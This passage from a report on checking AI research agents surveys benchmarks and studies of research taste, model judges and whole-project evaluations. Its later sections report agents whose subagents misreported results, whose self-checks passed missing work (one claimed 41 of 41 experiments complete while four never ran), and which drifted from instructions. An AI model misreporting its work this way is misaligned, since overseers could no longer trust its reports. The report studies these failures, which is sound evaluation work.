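| A model also used short pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| They ran every candidate and kept the best on validation data | 0.748 |
| They ran every candidate and kept the best on the hidden test | 0.759 |

In the last two rows, only the winner's running time counted towards the 24 hours, so no agent could achieve these scores within the real budget. They show how much a perfect choice at each step would have helped. Of the gain over a random choice that came from running everything and using the validation data, reading alone achieved 42% and pilots achieved 70%. These shares are rough, because a run with either preference model beat a run without one about 59% of the time, and both confidence intervals started barely above 50%.

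Foster and colleagues also tested the models on 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier runs. Three leading models that only read the programs picked the better program in each pair 65% to 67% of the time. With pilots, accuracy was 78.5% after five minutes and 84.0% after four hours, so most of the gain came in the first five minutes. Pilots predicted better when they used the full data rather than a sample, and worse when they removed the learning-rate schedule or simplified the data augmentation.

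All these comparisons leave out some close calls. Wen and colleagues dropped ties, Ren and colleagues kept only questions where the same option won with all ten random seeds, and Foster and colleagues dropped pairs with nearly equal scores from the main test. On another set that kept such pairs, accuracy from reading was only 59%, though other settings differed too. But choosing wrongly between two nearly equal options does little harm. A checker can allow for this by reporting average regret as well as the percentage of correct choices.

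### When running everything costs too much

Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each of the unpublished ideas that Wen and colleagues used. If rejected options took that long to run, few institutions would run every one, but they could run a random sample.

The checker should draw the sample of rejected options after the system has committed to its ranking, using random numbers the system cannot predict. If the system or a sympathetic reviewer chose which rejected options to run, they could pick weak ones to make the original choice look better. The chosen and sampled options also need the same budget and an executor that does not know which is which.

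Suppose a system picks one of five options in each round, and the checker also runs one of the four rejected options at random. This takes two experiments per round instead of the five needed to run every option. The average difference between the chosen and sampled results estimates how much better the system's choices are than the average rejected option. If the difference typically varies by 10 points from round to round, the checker needs about 32 rounds for an 80% chance of detecting a true average advantage of 5 points, and about 196 rounds for an advantage of 2 points. The checker could run fewer extra experiments per round by checking only a random tenth of the rounds, but would then need ten times as many rounds in all.

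A sample can also put an upper bound on how often the rejected options were better than the system's choice. If the checker runs 30 options sampled at random from those rejected over many rounds, and none beats the option chosen in its round, the checker can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of all the rejected options would have done so. Chance variation in the scores makes this less certain, so any close result needs repeating.

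But a small sample can't show that the system chose the best option. If one of 20 rejected options was better than the chosen one, a random sample of four would include it only 20% of the time. The checker can improve these odds by sampling the most promising options more often. For example, they could run the second choice in half of the rounds and the fifth choice in a tenth of them, then multiply the second choice's results by 2 and the fifth's by 10 when estimating totals. This weighting keeps the estimate unbiased, but one unusual result from a rarely sampled option can change it a lot.

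Another possibility is to run a short pilot of every option and a full experiment on only a random few. The full experiments would show how well pilots predict results in a given field. Foster and colleagues' five-minute pilots worked on programs that could train quickly, but a pilot may be much less informative when a method's benefits appear only after weeks of training.

Both approaches cover only the options the system wrote down. A system that listed four poor alternatives beside its favourite would appear to choose well. To prevent this, the checker can have a person or another model add proposals to the list before the system ranks it, and include them in the random draw.

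## Using expert judgement of proposals when no outcome is available

A checker can't run the rejected options if each one would occupy a team for months, or if the institution has to decide before any result could arrive. Other choices depend on how important a question is, which no experiment can measure. In all these cases, the checker has only the written proposals and the opinions of experts in the field.

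These opinions are useful evidence only if they depend more on the proposals than on who reads them. A checker can test this by having several experts judge the same proposals separately and measuring how often they agree. The AI safety researchers who took part in TASTE nearly failed this test at first, agreeing on 53% of pairs. Baig and colleagues then looked for conditions under which the researchers agreed more often.

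### Scores, discussion and confidence

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had written for a four-month fellowship. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote questions that might have prompted these proposals, such as how to anticipate attacks that a test's designers had not thought of. Baig and colleagues discarded weak questions, added some of their own and ended up with 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and several rounds of filtering, mostly by models, reduced these to three per question. One filter favoured proposals that resembled the human ones. Baig and colleagues thought this improved quality but made the proposals less novel, so the final 135 were probably fairly conventional.

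Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience judged the proposals, four for each question:

1. Each researcher read the three proposals alone, scored them from 1 (a typical language model's idea) to 5 (one worthy of an experienced full-time researcher) and stated weak, medium or strong confidence.
2. The four researchers split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements for about 12 minutes per question.
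3. Each researcher revised their own scores and confidence. Partners did not have to agree.
4. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair.

The last step matters because partners' views tend to converge when they talk, even if neither has learned anything. Agreement with people outside the discussion is better evidence that the discussion improved their judgement.

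| Stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone did not raise agreement. Agreement rose from 53% to 68% only when the researchers had talked and the checker kept only the judgements they felt strongly confident about, about a fifth of the total. Averaging each confident researcher's first score with their partner's gave 57%, so Baig and colleagues conclude that discussion adds something that averaging does not. The evidence for this is thin, because the 68% comes from 65 comparisons and its difference from the 59% before discussion could easily be chance.

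Requiring a minimum gap between the scores had a larger effect. Among confident judgements after discussion, agreement rose from 68% to 83% when the two scores differed by at least 2 points, though only 19 comparisons met this condition. For proposals written for different questions, agreement rose from 64% to 79%.

A checker should let experts call two proposals roughly equal, as Baig and colleagues did, because forcing a choice when experts see no clear difference adds random noise to the data. In a separate exercise, they had researchers compare human proposals with model-written ones, without discussing them or stating their confidence. Each kind won about half the time, but the researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time, so the even split is not evidence that the proposals were equally good.

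### What a ceiling of 77% means

To build the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least 2 points apart. They used that researcher's preference as the correct answer. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 qualifying pairs, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs.

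They estimate that other researchers agree with 77% of these labels. For many pairs, nobody in the other discussion group had scored both proposals, so they compared two different people's scores, one for each proposal. They think this slightly understates agreement, because some people score more generously than others. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. However, they tested the confidence and gap filters on the same ratings, which could make either figure somewhat too high.

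People often treat a figure like 77% as a ceiling on the score a model can get, but the true ceiling is higher. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently recognises it with probability a. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

A = a² + (1 − a)², which gives a = [1 + √(2A − 1)] / 2.

If A is 0.77, each researcher is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would therefore match about 87% of the labels and be marked wrong on the 13% that are incorrect.

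| Agreement between two researchers | Score of a perfect judge | Score of a judge who is right 80% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 53% | 62% | 57% |
| 68% | 80% | 68% |
| 77% | 87% | 72% |
| 83% | 91% | 74% |

Noisy labels pull every score towards 50%. With the researchers' first opinions as labels, a perfect judge would have scored only 62%, and a checker with 92 pairs could hardly have told that judge from a mediocre one. The calculation doesn't account for mistakes that the researchers share.

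Fable 5 scored 60%, the highest of the 19 models tested. Under the same assumptions, it picked the better proposal about 64% of the time. According to Baig and colleagues, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so Fable 5's true rate of picking the better proposal could be anywhere from about 50% to 77%. Kimi K3, at 59%, and Grok 4.5, at 58%, scored too close to Fable 5 to rank the three. Most models scored near chance. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored only 48% at its lowest effort setting.

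Some of the models' errors came from judging proposals by the wrong criterion. Both the researchers and the models had instructions to ignore how well a proposal answered its question. But when both proposals in a pair answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on how well the proposals answered it. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs with different questions and 31% right on the 18 pairs with the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. That is only about three pairs per model, but it suggests that part of the gap between models and researchers exists because the models failed to follow instructions.

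### What filtering for agreement leaves out

The filters remove the proposals that experts are unsure or divided about. An institution choosing between its last two proposals will have already rejected the weak ones, so it is probably facing one of these cases. A model that can distinguish a proposal scored 4 from one scored 2 may be useless at that stage. The choice can still matter when the scores are close, because experts may give the same score to a safe project and to an unusual one that could prove worthless or very valuable.

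Filtering also concentrates the labels among a few researchers. One supplied 38 of the 92, and three supplied 79. A model's score therefore depends mostly on how well it matches the taste of three people, though others usually agreed with them. A few proposals also have a large influence on the results. Removing the four most frequent ones leaves 52 pairs, on which human agreement is about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%, which reduces the gap from 17 points to 8.

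A checker who has to approve or reject a system's choice can't drop the difficult pairs, as a benchmark builder can, but can ask more experts. If each expert is right 62% of the time, as the first opinions in TASTE imply, and their errors are independent, a majority of five would be right 72% of the time. Experts from the same field probably share some errors, so the real gain would be smaller.

### Carrying out the ideas that experts had rated

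Experts can agree about a proposal and still be wrong about how the research will turn out. Two Stanford University studies tested this by collecting opinions of ideas and then having people carry out the ideas.

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared human ideas with ideas from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, on seven topics such as safety and mathematics. Forty-nine researchers each wrote one idea. The system generated 4,000 ideas per topic, removed duplicates, and ranked the remaining 200 or so by comparing them in pairs. For a third group, one author picked the best of the system's ideas by hand.

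To hide where each idea came from, the researchers had a language model rewrite every idea in the same style, and one of them checked that the content of the human ideas had not changed. In a small test, experts could then identify the AI ideas no better than chance. Anyone who asks experts to judge an AI system's choice should take similar precautions and also hide which option the system preferred.

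In 298 blind reviews, 79 experts gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The human ideas and those the system ranked highest did not differ significantly in feasibility or overall score. The human ideas may not have been their writers' best, since the writers placed them, on average, in the top 43% of their own past ideas.

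The reviewers did not agree much. Si and colleagues had half the reviewers pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, then compared those choices with the other half's judgements. Agreement was 56.1%, compared with 71.9% by the same measure for reviewers of finished papers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The reviewers' overall scores correlated closely with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with their scores for feasibility (0.10).

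In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea on a topic that researcher had chosen. Humans had written 19 of the ideas and the AI system had generated 24. The researchers carried out the ideas, spending an average of 103 hours each, and wrote short papers. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. A new group of 58 experts, who did not know where the ideas came from, reviewed the papers and code.

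| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After execution, the AI ideas lost their lead on all four measures, and their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. The human ideas were then ahead, but the difference was not significant with only 43 projects. The study is good evidence that the AI ideas' advantage disappeared, but much weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

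The fall may also be partly due to which ideas people happened to carry out. The 24 AI ideas they carried out averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness before execution, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the first study. The 19 human ideas averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all the human ones. Because reviewers' scores are noisy, high scores tend to fall and low ones tend to rise when somebody scores the same idea again. This could explain up to 0.8 points of the 1.83-point difference between the AI and human falls, but probably not the rest.

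Si and colleagues looked for other explanations. In six of the AI projects, people had replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but the result held when those projects were excluded. The reviewers' comments were more informative, showing that before execution many had assumed the method would work and judged how interesting that would be. Once reviewers saw results, they noticed missing baselines, heavy computing requirements and methods that hardly improved on simple ones.

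The early scores predicted the later ones poorly, which is the most relevant result for a checker. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. For novelty, both correlations were slightly negative. These samples are too small to show that early opinions are worthless. With 24 projects, a measured correlation of −0.09 is compatible with a true one of up to about 0.3, and noise in both sets of reviews would partly hide any real relationship. But the study gives no reason to trust the early scores. The experts in the forecasting study by Wen and colleagues did no better, picking the more successful of two methods about half the time.

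Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so the scores are a poor guide to the ideas of current systems. The finding about reviewers is less likely to be out of date. It is also relevant to TASTE, where researchers tended to prefer the proposals that models judged more novel. Nobody has carried out those proposals, so we can't tell whether a model that learned to match the researchers would be learning good judgement or only their preference for novelty.

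Expert opinion is probably most useful for objections that somebody can check, such as a missing baseline or a dataset that doesn't exist. One of the AI ideas relied on such a dataset, and the researcher who carried it out had to drop that part. A checker can ask reviewers to list these objections separately from their overall impression, and to predict a specific result so the prediction can be scored later.

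### Citations and the authors' next step

Expert time is expensive, so some researchers use citation data from published papers instead. Besides the citation counts mentioned earlier, they use citation velocity, which is how quickly a paper gathers citations. These data are plentiful, and nobody has to judge the papers again.

Citation rates reward work that many people can use quickly. A small change to a popular training method may gather citations within weeks, while a careful demonstration that a popular method doesn't work may gather few, even if it saves other teams months. Well-known authors and fashionable subjects also attract citations, regardless of whether the project was a good choice. An AI system that learned to choose projects by citation rates would favour crowded fields and avoid neglected problems.

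Another substitute for an outcome is the next step that researchers took in a published project. A tester shows a model the start of the project, hides the rest and checks whether the model proposes the same step. The researchers knew the field and had a real budget at stake, so their choice is more informative than a quick opinion.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) represents the execution study as a graph of linked questions, limitations, results and insights. After finding that the AI ideas' scores fell more, Si and colleagues ruled out changes made during execution, including the switch to automatic evaluation, as the cause. They then compared the reviewers' comments. A tester could, for example, hide these two steps and ask a model what to do after the first result.

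A model that suggested checking whether the chosen ideas had been lucky in their first reviews would get no credit, because that sensible step isn't in the graph. The comparison rewards predictable suggestions and penalises good alternatives. It also treats the published path as the right one, though the authors may have chosen it because they were short of time or a reviewer asked for it. Papers usually leave out abandoned attempts, so the step that appears next may not be the one the authors tried next. If the paper is old enough to be in the training data, a model may have memorised it.

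A match with the authors' choice is therefore moderate evidence that a proposed step is reasonable, while a mismatch is weak evidence that it isn't. A tester can get better evidence about the unmatched proposals by giving them to experts who don't know which step the authors took.

### Model judges that approve too much

Language models can judge thousands of proposals for little money, but their judgements need checking too. In the first Stanford study, the best model judge agreed with the experts on 53.3% of the ideas, slightly less than the experts agreed with each other. The same judge had done better on pairs of conference papers rewritten as proposals, picking the accepted paper over the rejected one in 71.4% of pairs. A good score on conference papers therefore does not guarantee good judgement about new ideas.

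*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise a proposal whose experiments could not properly test its hypothesis. Ho and colleagues took 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR between 2022 and 2026 and had a model extract each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan without the results. They labelled each paper sound or unsound based on whether the conference reviewers' average soundness score was high or low, and left out papers with scores in between or where reviewers disagreed a lot.

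Twelve models received two versions of the instructions, a standard one to give a structured assessment and a strict one to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong.

| | Unsound proposals approved | Sound proposals approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of twelve models, standard | 74.0% | 91.8% |
| Average of twelve models, strict | 19.9% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 71.8% | 97.2% |
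| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 27.8% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 35.4% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 0% | 0% |

With the standard instructions, the models approved about three in four unsound proposals. The strict instructions mostly made them reject more proposals, both sound and unsound. If sound and unsound proposals were equally common, the average model would have judged 59% correctly with the standard instructions and 58% with the strict ones. With the strict instructions, Opus 4.6 improved from 63% to 69%, but GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal.

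Suppose that 30 of 100 proposals are sound. With the standard instructions, the average model would approve 79 proposals, including 52 unsound ones. With the strict instructions, it would approve 25, including 14 unsound ones, and reject 19 of the 30 sound proposals. In both cases, the approved proposals would need further review before they could safely be funded.

The 74% may overstate the problem, because the conference reviewers had read the whole paper and may have scored it low for poor execution or weak results, which the models could not see in the plan. Ho and colleagues therefore had twelve machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved an average of 64.8% of those the researchers considered unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so these labels are also noisy. All twelve models are older than today's leading ones,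 which could approve fewer unsound proposals.

Model judges and human reviewers may differ in how they weigh criteria as well as in how strict they are. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work in which model-written reviews of papers focused too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews. But the approval rates in *SoundnessBench* show that focusing on validity doesn't guarantee judging it well. Model judges reward plans that look complete and plausible, which is a particular problem when another language model wrote them.

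Before relying on a model judge, a checker can give it a mix of sound and knowingly flawed proposals from the same field, with the same instructions it will get in actual use, and measure how often it accepts flawed proposals and rejects sound ones. The checker also needs to repeat the test with the proposals in a different order. In TASTE, reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by an average of up to 25 percentage points.

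## Having experts grade a whole project

Experts can't tell from a proposal how a system would run the project. Some research decisions arise only once the work is under way, such as how much of the budget to spend on exploring, when to abandon an approach and return to an earlier idea (backtracking), and when the evidence is good enough to answer the question. A system can pick a sensible next experiment every time and still spend 35 of its 40 hours on an idea it should have dropped after five. An evaluator can check these decisions by giving the system a whole project and having experts grade the result.

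### What an accepted paper proves

Scientific conferences already have experts grade whole projects through peer review. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, used peer review to test The AI Scientist, a system that proposes an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. They gave it the theme of an ICLR 2025 workshop on the limitations of deep learning and submitted three of its papers there. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. They gave one of the three papers scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but Lu and colleagues had decided in advance to withdraw every AI-written paper. The other two papers did not reach the standard for acceptance.

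The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions. At that rate, three typical submissions would average about two acceptances and would get one or none 22% of the time. One acceptance out of three therefore doesn't suggest that the system writes better papers than the workshop's usual authors, though three papers are too few to show that it writes worse ones. People had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, so the three papers don't show how often the system produces something worth submitting. The team itself judged that none of the three met the standard of the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions.

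Lu and colleagues reported both failures and said they had tried no other venue. But other developers could submit many papers and report only the acceptances, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* If each paper had a 20% chance of acceptance, ten submissions would produce at least one acceptance 89% of the time.

Reviewers also disagree about the same paper. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. Both figures can be true because conferences reject most papers. If each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they disagree on 25, each accepts 12 or 13 that the other rejects.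 Two committees that chose their 25 papers at random would disagree on 37 or 38, so the real committees did better than chance, but not by much.

An acceptance shows that a system has produced at least one paper that a few reviewers at one venue thought good enough to accept. It doesn't show how reliably the system can do this unless we also know how many papers were submitted. It is also weak evidence that the results are correct, since NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but not to verify every line.

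### Shadow evaluations

In a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper without seeing the paper, and the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues wanted graders who knew the question better than an ordinary reviewer, and the paper's authors have spent months on it. Because the paper is unpublished, the agent can't look up the findings or remember them from training.

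The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One is about whether researchers can separate a language model's "personas", its stable patterns of behaviour, into traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other is about how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables becomes less accurate on new data, before the right answers are known. The authors wrote out the questions without hinting at promising methods, and helped set budgets they considered sufficient.

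Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold (the program that gives a model its tools, instructions and memory). Each had six days, $3,000 in model credit, further credit for processors and full web access. People stepped in to repair a fault in the scaffold, extend the original deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft, but they did not supply research ideas.

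| Criterion | Personas paper | Tabular paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents' engineering was much better than these scores suggest. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed crashing processors without help, although most of the coauthors surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. The graders also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in the final papers. The main agent gave parts of the work to subagents, which misreported results five times, and it caught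 every case. The low scores therefore mostly reflect the agents' poor writing and the decisions they made after their first hypotheses.

### Five failure modes in the logs

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs to find out why the projects had failed, and identified five failure modes. One was poor judgement about what a publishable paper requires. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration, but it settled on a method after five hours, when a quick first test gave positive results. It then picked five traits by hand, such as "formal" and "cheerful", and measured them mainly by counting words typical of each trait. The grader, David Africa, pointed out that this measure might be circular, since a model trained on text typical of a trait will use those words.

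The agents also responded to criticism without creativity. Each had a reviewing subagent that saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance over many rounds of revision. The reviewer found many of the faults that the human graders later found. For example, the tabular agent tested six signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Its reviewer objected that six failures did not establish this, which was also the main objection of the human grader, Viet Nguyen. The agent could have designed a stronger test, but it kept its approach and added caveats. The reviews listed serious faults like this one among many minor ones, and the agents seem to have given them similar weight. The agents also gave too much weight to favourable comments from the most lenient of the three outside reviewing programs available to them.

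This does not show that the AI reviewers could tell good research from bad. Both papers deserved rejection, so a program that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge.

Backtracking was another weakness. The tabular agent considered six approaches and ruled out all of them within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never again changed its overall approach. It could have started subagents that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but it rarely did. The instructions may have contributed, because they required a paper and did not let the agent report failure.

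The agents also managed their resources badly. Both spent less than half of their model credit, although they could check the balance at any time. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that they spent $1,130 and $1,235. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents misjudge time because they learned from human writing, and that they don't recognise they can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

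The last failure mode was instruction drift, in which an agent follows fewer of its instructions as a run goes on. Early in their runs, both agents acknowledged the rules about exploration time, but they later ignored them. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

To see whether OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 had caused the failure, the team repeated the tabular project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, with the same time and credit. The scaffold restarted the agent with a new review whenever it stopped early. This agent found real data in which conditions had changed, whereas the first had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But it also ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and contributed nothing new. It made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on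 trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly. The only evidence that this run failed in the same way is Kirgis and colleagues' own assessment, because they report no score from the original authors.

### How much two rejections show

Kirgis and colleagues accept that two papers are a small sample, and note that grading in this depth takes an expert days. The rejections are weak evidence of an agent's success rate but better evidence of how agents fail, because similar faults appeared with different questions, models and scaffolds.

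The graders also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, which might have influenced their grading. Africa complained that the agent's work "basically misses the point of our paper", in a comment he said he would leave out of a real review. Both graders are also coauthors of the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues respond that the papers were unmistakably poor, and they have released the reviews and much of the other material so that others can judge. The agents' own reviewers, which had no competing paper, also recommended rejection, though mostly a weak one. Bias is therefore more likely to have affected the exact scores than the verdicts. A blind review by outside experts, as in the Stanford studies, would test for this bias.

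In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two members of the team say that their well-known position in the debate on self-improving AI could have influenced the study. The paper describes this position as doubt that such systems will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. The two recruited coauthors with other views and want critics on the core team of future studies.

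The objection about scaffolds is harder to dismiss. The fault in OpenClaw forced the agent to restart its session 14 times in the tabular project and five times in the other, and each time it lost some of what it had learned. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report in *Nature*, cites an outside expert's view that a scaffold with stricter controls would solve some of the problems. Kirgis and colleagues answer that the two runs failed in similar ways despite the different numbers of restarts, and that the run in Codex failed too. They also had Claude Fable 5 rewrite the scaffold after pilot runs, but this helped little. The fault in OpenClaw is therefore unlikely to explain everything, but a scaffold that forced the agent to start again after several rejections might still help.

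The study by Kirgis and colleagues also lacks a human baseline. The original papers took months, and nobody gave a competent researcher the same question and six days. The study therefore shows that the agents fell short of a conference paper, but not that a person would have done better in the same time.

Opus 4.8 is also no longer a leading model. Newer models did much better in *TasteVal*, though most of its tasks had a clear metric. Kirgis and colleagues planned further shadow evaluations with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but do not seem to have published any results yet.

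### Grading the files as well as the paper

Larger evaluations depend mostly on AI graders, and what those graders can see matters. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents choose and carry out projects in 13 areas of computer science, which produced 117 papers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the lenient program from the shadow evaluations, saw only the manuscripts. Three other AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs. Two of the researchers then checked every paper against its files.

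| Agent | Score from the manuscript | Score with code and logs | Paper contradicts its files | Too few experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 26% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 41% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 82% |

On the manuscripts alone, Claude Code seemed to match human researchers. Its manuscripts scored 5.45, between the same reviewer's averages for papers that ICLR had accepted (5.59) and rejected (5.34). But those averages are only 0.25 points apart, so the manuscripts' score is weak evidence of their quality. Human reviewers' scores put 1.52 points between the same accepted and rejected papers, though this comparison favours the humans because their scores helped to decide which papers ICLR accepted. The AI reviewer that Lu and colleagues built for The AI Scientist was also too generous, accepting 52%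 of the papers that ICLR had rejected in 2025 as well as 83% of those it had accepted.

When reviewers also had the code and logs, scores fell for all three agents and Claude Code's lead over Codex nearly disappeared. Part of the drop may be due to different reviewers, since Zhang and colleagues did not have the same reviewer grade each paper with and without the files. They conclude that none of the 117 papers would meet the standard of a leading conference. The evidence is strongest on whether the papers were honest and adequately tested, because their own check covered those questions but not originality. All three models are now several generations old.

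### Conditions set by scientists

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 15 projects in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, each proposed one or more unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and stated what a successful one would have to show. The agents received the research direction and all the success conditions in advance, so they did not have to choose the question. In about half of the projects, though, they had to work out which experiment would answer it.

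Nine agents wrote a paper for each project, with no time limit and up to five rounds to improve it. A paper counted as valid only if it met every condition on honesty, completeness and scientific success, and none of the 135 papers did. The table shows some of the agents.

| Agent | Papers that passed every honesty check (of 15) | Scientists' conditions met | Papers that met at least 90% of the success conditions (of 15) |
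| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 84% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 80% | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 75% | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 71% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 60% | 0 |

The all-or-nothing rule partly explains the score of zero. An agent that met each of 30 independent conditions 84% of the time would meet all of them in only about one paper in 200. Another reason is that many of the conditions were about paperwork, and 128 papers lacked a required file or record, such as a dated plan written before the experiments. But 83 of the papers also missed the scientific targets, so they would have failed under a more lenient rule too. Opus 5.5 met many more conditions than Opus 4.8, so the poor results in the shadow evaluations probably understate what current agents can do.

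Some of the same failures remained. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58. In 34, it recognised that it had missed a requirement but carried on without fixing it. Fable 5 had planned to test four variants of a method at two settings, but its program tested them at only one. Fable 5 then based its completion check on the program's list of experiments instead of the original plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 complete although four planned experiments had never started. More time would not obviously have helped, because a given agent's longer runs scored no better than its shorter ones.

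The scientists set the standard, but GPT-6 Astra graded the papers, including its own. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had a model from another company regrade 30 of the papers for honesty. It ranked the companies' groups of agents in the same order but passed twice as many papers. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the pass rate, though 30 papers are too few to establish either. Here too, human grades for a random sample would show which AI grader to trust.

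Alfaqeeh and colleagues also examined 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers. About four in five of the unsupported claims used a number that was in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A grader who only searched the files for the number would have accepted 87% to 95% of these claims, so graders need to establish which run produced the number. The researchers wrote a program that does this by comparing the text around a claim with the labels in the files. People agreed with the program on 78 of the 85 claims it certified, but it certified only about a quarter of those it examined. Most of the others were also traceable, so a person needs to check the claims the program can't certify, and its failure to certify a claim isn't evidence of misconduct.

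## Checking an evaluation method that an AI chose or built

A checker can trace every number in a paper to the run that produced it and still reach the wrong conclusion, because the numbers may measure the wrong thing. When an AI system has chosen or built the measure, that choice deserves more scrutiny than any other in the project. A poor measure distorts every later comparison, including the ones the system uses to decide what to try next, whereas a poor choice of experiment wastes only that experiment. Repetition doesn't correct the error. If a measure overrates a method by 3 points, a hundred repetitions will give a more precise score that is still 3 points too high.

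Suppose the Researcher in the sample project had to make its own test and set aside part of the raw pool for it. The pool is full of cookie notices and menus, but the real score uses clean text. A model trained on cookie notices predicts them well, so filtering them out would tend to worsen results on the Researcher's test. The Researcher could interpret those results correctly and still be wrong about how filtering affects the real score.

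A checker can examine such a measure in this order:

1. State what the measure should capture.
2. Try it on control cases, whose answers the checker already knows.
3. Compare it with an independent measure.
4. Look for leaked answers.
5. Fix the measure before anyone sees the results.
6. Keep a held-out test for the end.

### What the measure should capture

Before reading the system's code, the checker writes down what should raise the score and what should leave it unchanged. They then compare this description with what the code does.

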